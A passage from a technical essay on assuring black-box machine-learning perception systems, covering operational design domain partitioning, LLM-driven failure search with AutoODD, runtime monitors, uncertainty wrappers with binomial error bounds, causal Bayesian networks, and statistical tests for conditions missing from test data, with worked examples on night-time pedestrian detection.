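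Wiesbrock proposes a "uniformity hypothesis", under which engineers should keep dividing the ODD until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all cases in a class. A class that combines dry and wet nights violates this hypothesis. Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly find such a division systematically in practice, and recommends making the classes as fine as possible. However, ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 classes. If each class needed 1,460 cases, the test would require about 1.5 million cases.

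### Searching for failures with AutoODD

Testers who can create test cases on demand can concentrate on conditions where failures seem likely. In *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025), a language model acts as the tester. It receives a list of categories, such as weather and time of day, and chooses one keyword from each. A tool turns the keywords into an image and runs the black-box system on it. The language model uses the result to choose the next test, and finally summarises where the system fails.

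The method also fits a separate Gaussian process to the results for each category. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the outcome of an untested input from the outcomes of similar tested inputs, and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. In some runs, it overrode the language model's choice in about one in ten steps.

In the first experiment, a network had to recognise a digit and its colour. With ten digits and ten colours, there were 100 possible inputs. Martin and colleagues planted failures by removing every 7, everything in cyan, or ten random combinations from the training data. AutoODD found the failures much faster when they followed a pattern. It did best with the missing colour and worst with the random combinations.

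The second experiment used AirTrack, a system that detects other aircraft from a plane's camera images. Five categories (time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather) gave 1,440 combinations, and an image generator produced the scenes. AutoODD found failures faster when the Gaussian processes occasionally overrode the language model's choice of test than when the overrides were random. It found many fewer failures without any overrides. Letting the language model determine when to query the Gaussian processes worked worse than the fixed overrides, partly because the language model sometimes repeated a test.

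Repeating tests is the simplest way to discover that the categories are incomplete, although it wastes effort if they are complete. The AirTrack categories don't include the path of the other aircraft, which the tool took from real recordings. If the same five keywords produced a failure with one path and a success with another, the path might be a missing dimension. The difference could also come from the image generator, which may draw the same keywords in different ways. An expert currently has to define the categories, so the search can find bad combinations of listed conditions but can't add new conditions. Martin and colleagues plan to let the language model go beyond this fixed vocabulary.

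### Three kinds of monitor

An ODD protects people only if something detects when the system has left it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts the programs that check a system during use into three types. Its example is a network that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft.

| Monitor | What it checks | What it does on a wet night if wetness is not recorded |
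|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Whether the operating conditions are permitted | Raises no alarm |
| Out-of-distribution monitor | Whether the input resembles the training data | May raise an alarm if the training data contained few wet roads |
| Out-of-model-scope monitor | Whether the network is likely to be wrong on this input | May raise an alarm if wetness affects the signals it uses |

Dario and colleagues note that researchers developed these types largely in isolation, and argue for combining them. Some monitors in the last two groups read the network's internal signals, which the buyer of a black-box system may not have, but an ODD monitor works without those signals.

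### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper is a program that estimates how likely each output of a black-box system is to be wrong. It measures quality factors, such as rain or darkness, using other sensors or programs. A decision tree then sorts the current case into a leaf, a group of cases with similar recorded conditions. For each leaf, engineers have calculated the error rate on separate calibration data and added a statistical safety margin. A second component checks whether the system is within its intended scope, for example by comparing a car's position with a map.

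The margin comes from the binomial distribution. If the system made k errors in a leaf with n calibration cases, the upper bound b at 99% confidence is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur only 1% of the time:

Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.01, summed from j = 0 to k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The table applies this to the detector at night.

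| Leaf | Cases | Misses | Miss rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 10,000 | 380 | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Night, dry road | 9,000 | 180 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Night, wet road | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% | 23% |

If the wrapper has no measurement of wetness, it can use only the leaf in the top row. It then reports an uncertainty of 4.3% on every night, wet or dry, which is within the 5% limit. With only 1,000 calibration cases and 38 misses, the reported uncertainty would have been about 5.5%, which exceeds the limit. Collecting more data therefore makes the wrapper permit night driving, because the margin accounts for a small sample but not for a missing factor.

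Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, explain how to include the risk of leaving the intended scope. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside it, so they assume that the system always fails there. If s is the probability of being out of scope, then

total failure probability ≤ b · (1 − s) + s

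For the night leaf with s = 0.2%, the total is 4.5%. Engineers usually have to estimate s partly from expert opinion. A wet night within the permitted area counts as out of scope only if someone has listed it.

Small errors in the test data can use up much of the permitted failure rate. In another example from Kläs and colleagues, a network is allowed to miss at most 0.2% of stop signs. To show with 99.99% confidence that it meets this requirement, it must miss fewer than 149 signs in a test on 100,000 images. If up to 0.1% of the images could be mislabelled, it must miss fewer than 64.

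### Results for pedestrians and blood cells

Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, tested uncertainty wrappers on a pedestrian detector in the driving simulator CARLA. The quality factors included distance, occlusion, rain, fog and road wetness. They fitted the decision tree to about 1.2 million cases with evenly varied weather. They then used about 400,000 cases each for calibration and evaluation, with weather sampled from ten years of German records.

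They scored the estimates by their average squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one. The tree scored 0.122, compared with 0.203 for giving every case the average error rate. It almost never underestimated a group's error rate, which is a good result for calibration, but it explained only about 40% of the variance in whether the detector was right. The calibration and evaluation data came from the same simulator and weather records, so the test couldn't measure the effect of factors outside the simulator.

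A decision tree that splits at 15 metres can give very different estimates for pedestrians at 14.9 and 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother methods. A random forest had a slightly better overall score of 0.119, but all five appeared much more overconfident than the tree. This may be partly because of how the analysis grouped cases. A tree gives every case in a leaf the same estimate, which an analyst can compare with the leaf's error rate, while the smoother methods give almost every case its own estimate. If the analysis grouped cases by identical estimates, many groups would contain a single case with an error rate of 0 or 100%, and even good estimates would look badly calibrated.

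In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) applied wrappers to networks that identify types of blood cell. They calibrated the wrappers on 2.3 million measurements from only 33 donors. For each new donor, they added up the uncertainties to get a range for the share of each cell type. The ranges usually contained the true share, but some were too narrow.

Jöckel and colleagues suspect that this happened because the binomial formula treats the 2.3 million measurements as independent, although measurements from the same donor are not. If an unrecorded property of a donor's blood makes the cells harder to identify, it affects tens of thousands of measurements, and the calibration data show how such properties vary across only 33 donors. Images from a single drive are not independent either.

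Jöckel and colleagues also tested whether extra factors improved the estimates. For natural killer cells, factors that described how the measurements clustered within a blood sample reduced the squared error by about 10%. The same factors did not improve the estimates for T cells and B cells, where the networks made fewer errors.

### Bayesian networks built from risk analysis

A wrapper's decision tree uses conditions that predicted errors in the data. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) starts from hazards instead. One hazard for an automated parking system is failing to detect an object. Analysts list the events that could lead to or follow from the hazard, build a fault tree, and attach measurable conditions to each event. The method then turns the tree into a Bayesian network, with a table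 of probabilities for each event given its causes. Experts fill in the tables, and data can refine them later.

While the car drives, its sensors measure the current weather, lighting and speed. The network combines these measurements with estimates of the training data's completeness and the detector's uncertainty to calculate how much confidence to place in the detector at that moment. The network can represent a condition that is missing from the test data, as long as an expert has thought of it. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated this approach in the CARLA simulator, but they did not report how well the confidence values predicted actual failures.

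Such a network can include a condition but leave out one of its effects. Their table of conditions links rain, fog and snow to object detection, but links wet road surfaces only to braking. If the rain has stopped but the road is still wet, a network with only these links would lower confidence in the brakes but not in the detector, even if reflections from the road were causing the detector to miss objects.

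The method can also refine the limits of the ODD by fitting a decision tree to simulated drives. One published rule permits vehicle lighting only up to about 60 lux when the sun is low, although brighter headlights should normally help a camera. Such a limit may mean that the tree was fitted to too little data, or that brighter lighting coincided with some unrecorded difficulty in the simulated drives. Experts who review the learned limits may find a missing feature by asking why a limit is the opposite of what they would expect.

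### Unexplained error within a cell

All these methods divide cases into cells, which may be classes, leaves or combinations of keywords. A list of hits and misses alone can't show that a cell mixes wet and dry cases, because the list would look the same if every pedestrian in the cell had the same 3.8% chance of being missed.

Grouping the cases by night can reveal the difference. Suppose evaluators record 100 pedestrians on each of 100 nights. If the miss rate were the same every night, the number of misses per night would average 3.8 with a variance of

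100 × 0.038 × 0.962 = 3.7

With ten wet nights and 90 dry ones, the average is still 3.8. But the detector misses about 20 pedestrians on each wet night and two on each dry night, so the variance is about 32, nearly nine times as large. Evaluators who see this variance know that something differed between nights, and can look for what the ten bad nights had in common. Like comparing duplicate jobs on supercomputers, this measures variation that the recorded features don't explain.

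The test detects only features that the cases in a group share. If dark clothing caused the misses and about the same share of people wore it every night, the variance would be close to 3.7. The test can also give false alarms, for example when the same pedestrian appears in many images and the evaluators count each image separately. The evaluators also need to know where the pedestrians really were, and the data must include some of the bad nights.

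### Unfamiliar images inside the ODD

A detector of unfamiliar raw inputs can flag a condition nobody has listed, and it doesn't need the correct answers for those inputs. The most informative alarms come from images that satisfy every written condition of the ODD but look unlike the training data. Such an image may be what EASA calls a novelty, an input that an additional parameter would place outside the ODD. If reviewers find that many of these images show a flooded road, for example, they can add a parameter for flooding.

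A detector of unfamiliar inputs can find gaps in the training data, but it can't find conditions that the data cover and the network has learned badly, like some of the traffic signs in the example from Hodge and colleagues. If 10% of the training images showed wet roads, a wet night will look familiar and cause no alarm, however badly the network handles it. The detector also can't respond to a feature that leaves no trace in the raw input, such as a pedestrian too dark for the camera to register.

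Kläs and colleagues add that engineers can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm, but not what share of unfamiliar inputs it catches, because nobody has a representative sample of those inputs. They recommend these detectors as a last line of defence, but do not rely on them when calculating a failure probability. By contrast, engineers can estimate how often a position check will detect that a car has left Germany.

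False alarms can also overwhelm reviewers. If a detector flags 1% of ordinary images and a fleet sends in a million images a day, reviewers would have to look through about 10,000 harmless images daily to find the few that matter.

### Counting surprises

Engineers can also keep a log of surprises, meaning failures and near misses that no recorded condition explains. If they sort these by apparent cause, the number of causes that have appeared only once indicates how many are still to come. A standard estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

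chance that the next surprise has a new cause ≈ causes seen exactly once / total number of surprises

Suppose a fleet has logged 60 surprises in 300,000 kilometres, and 12 of the causes have appeared only once. About 20% of future surprises should then have a new cause. At one surprise every 5,000 kilometres, that is one new cause every 25,000 kilometres. If this distance grows as the fleet keeps driving in the same area, the list of conditions is probably becoming more complete. If it shrinks, either the surroundings are changing or the ODD lacks something important.

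The estimate assumes that the fleet keeps meeting the same mix of conditions, so it can't predict what will happen in a new city or after a software update. It also gives a harmless new cause the same weight as a deadly one. The number of logged surprises may fall simply because safety drivers have become used to a problem and stopped reporting it.

The log also depends on what people find surprising. A reviewer who expects the detector to miss some pedestrians at night may file every miss on a wet road under "darkness". The log would then show an increase in misses caused by darkness, with no record of wetness.
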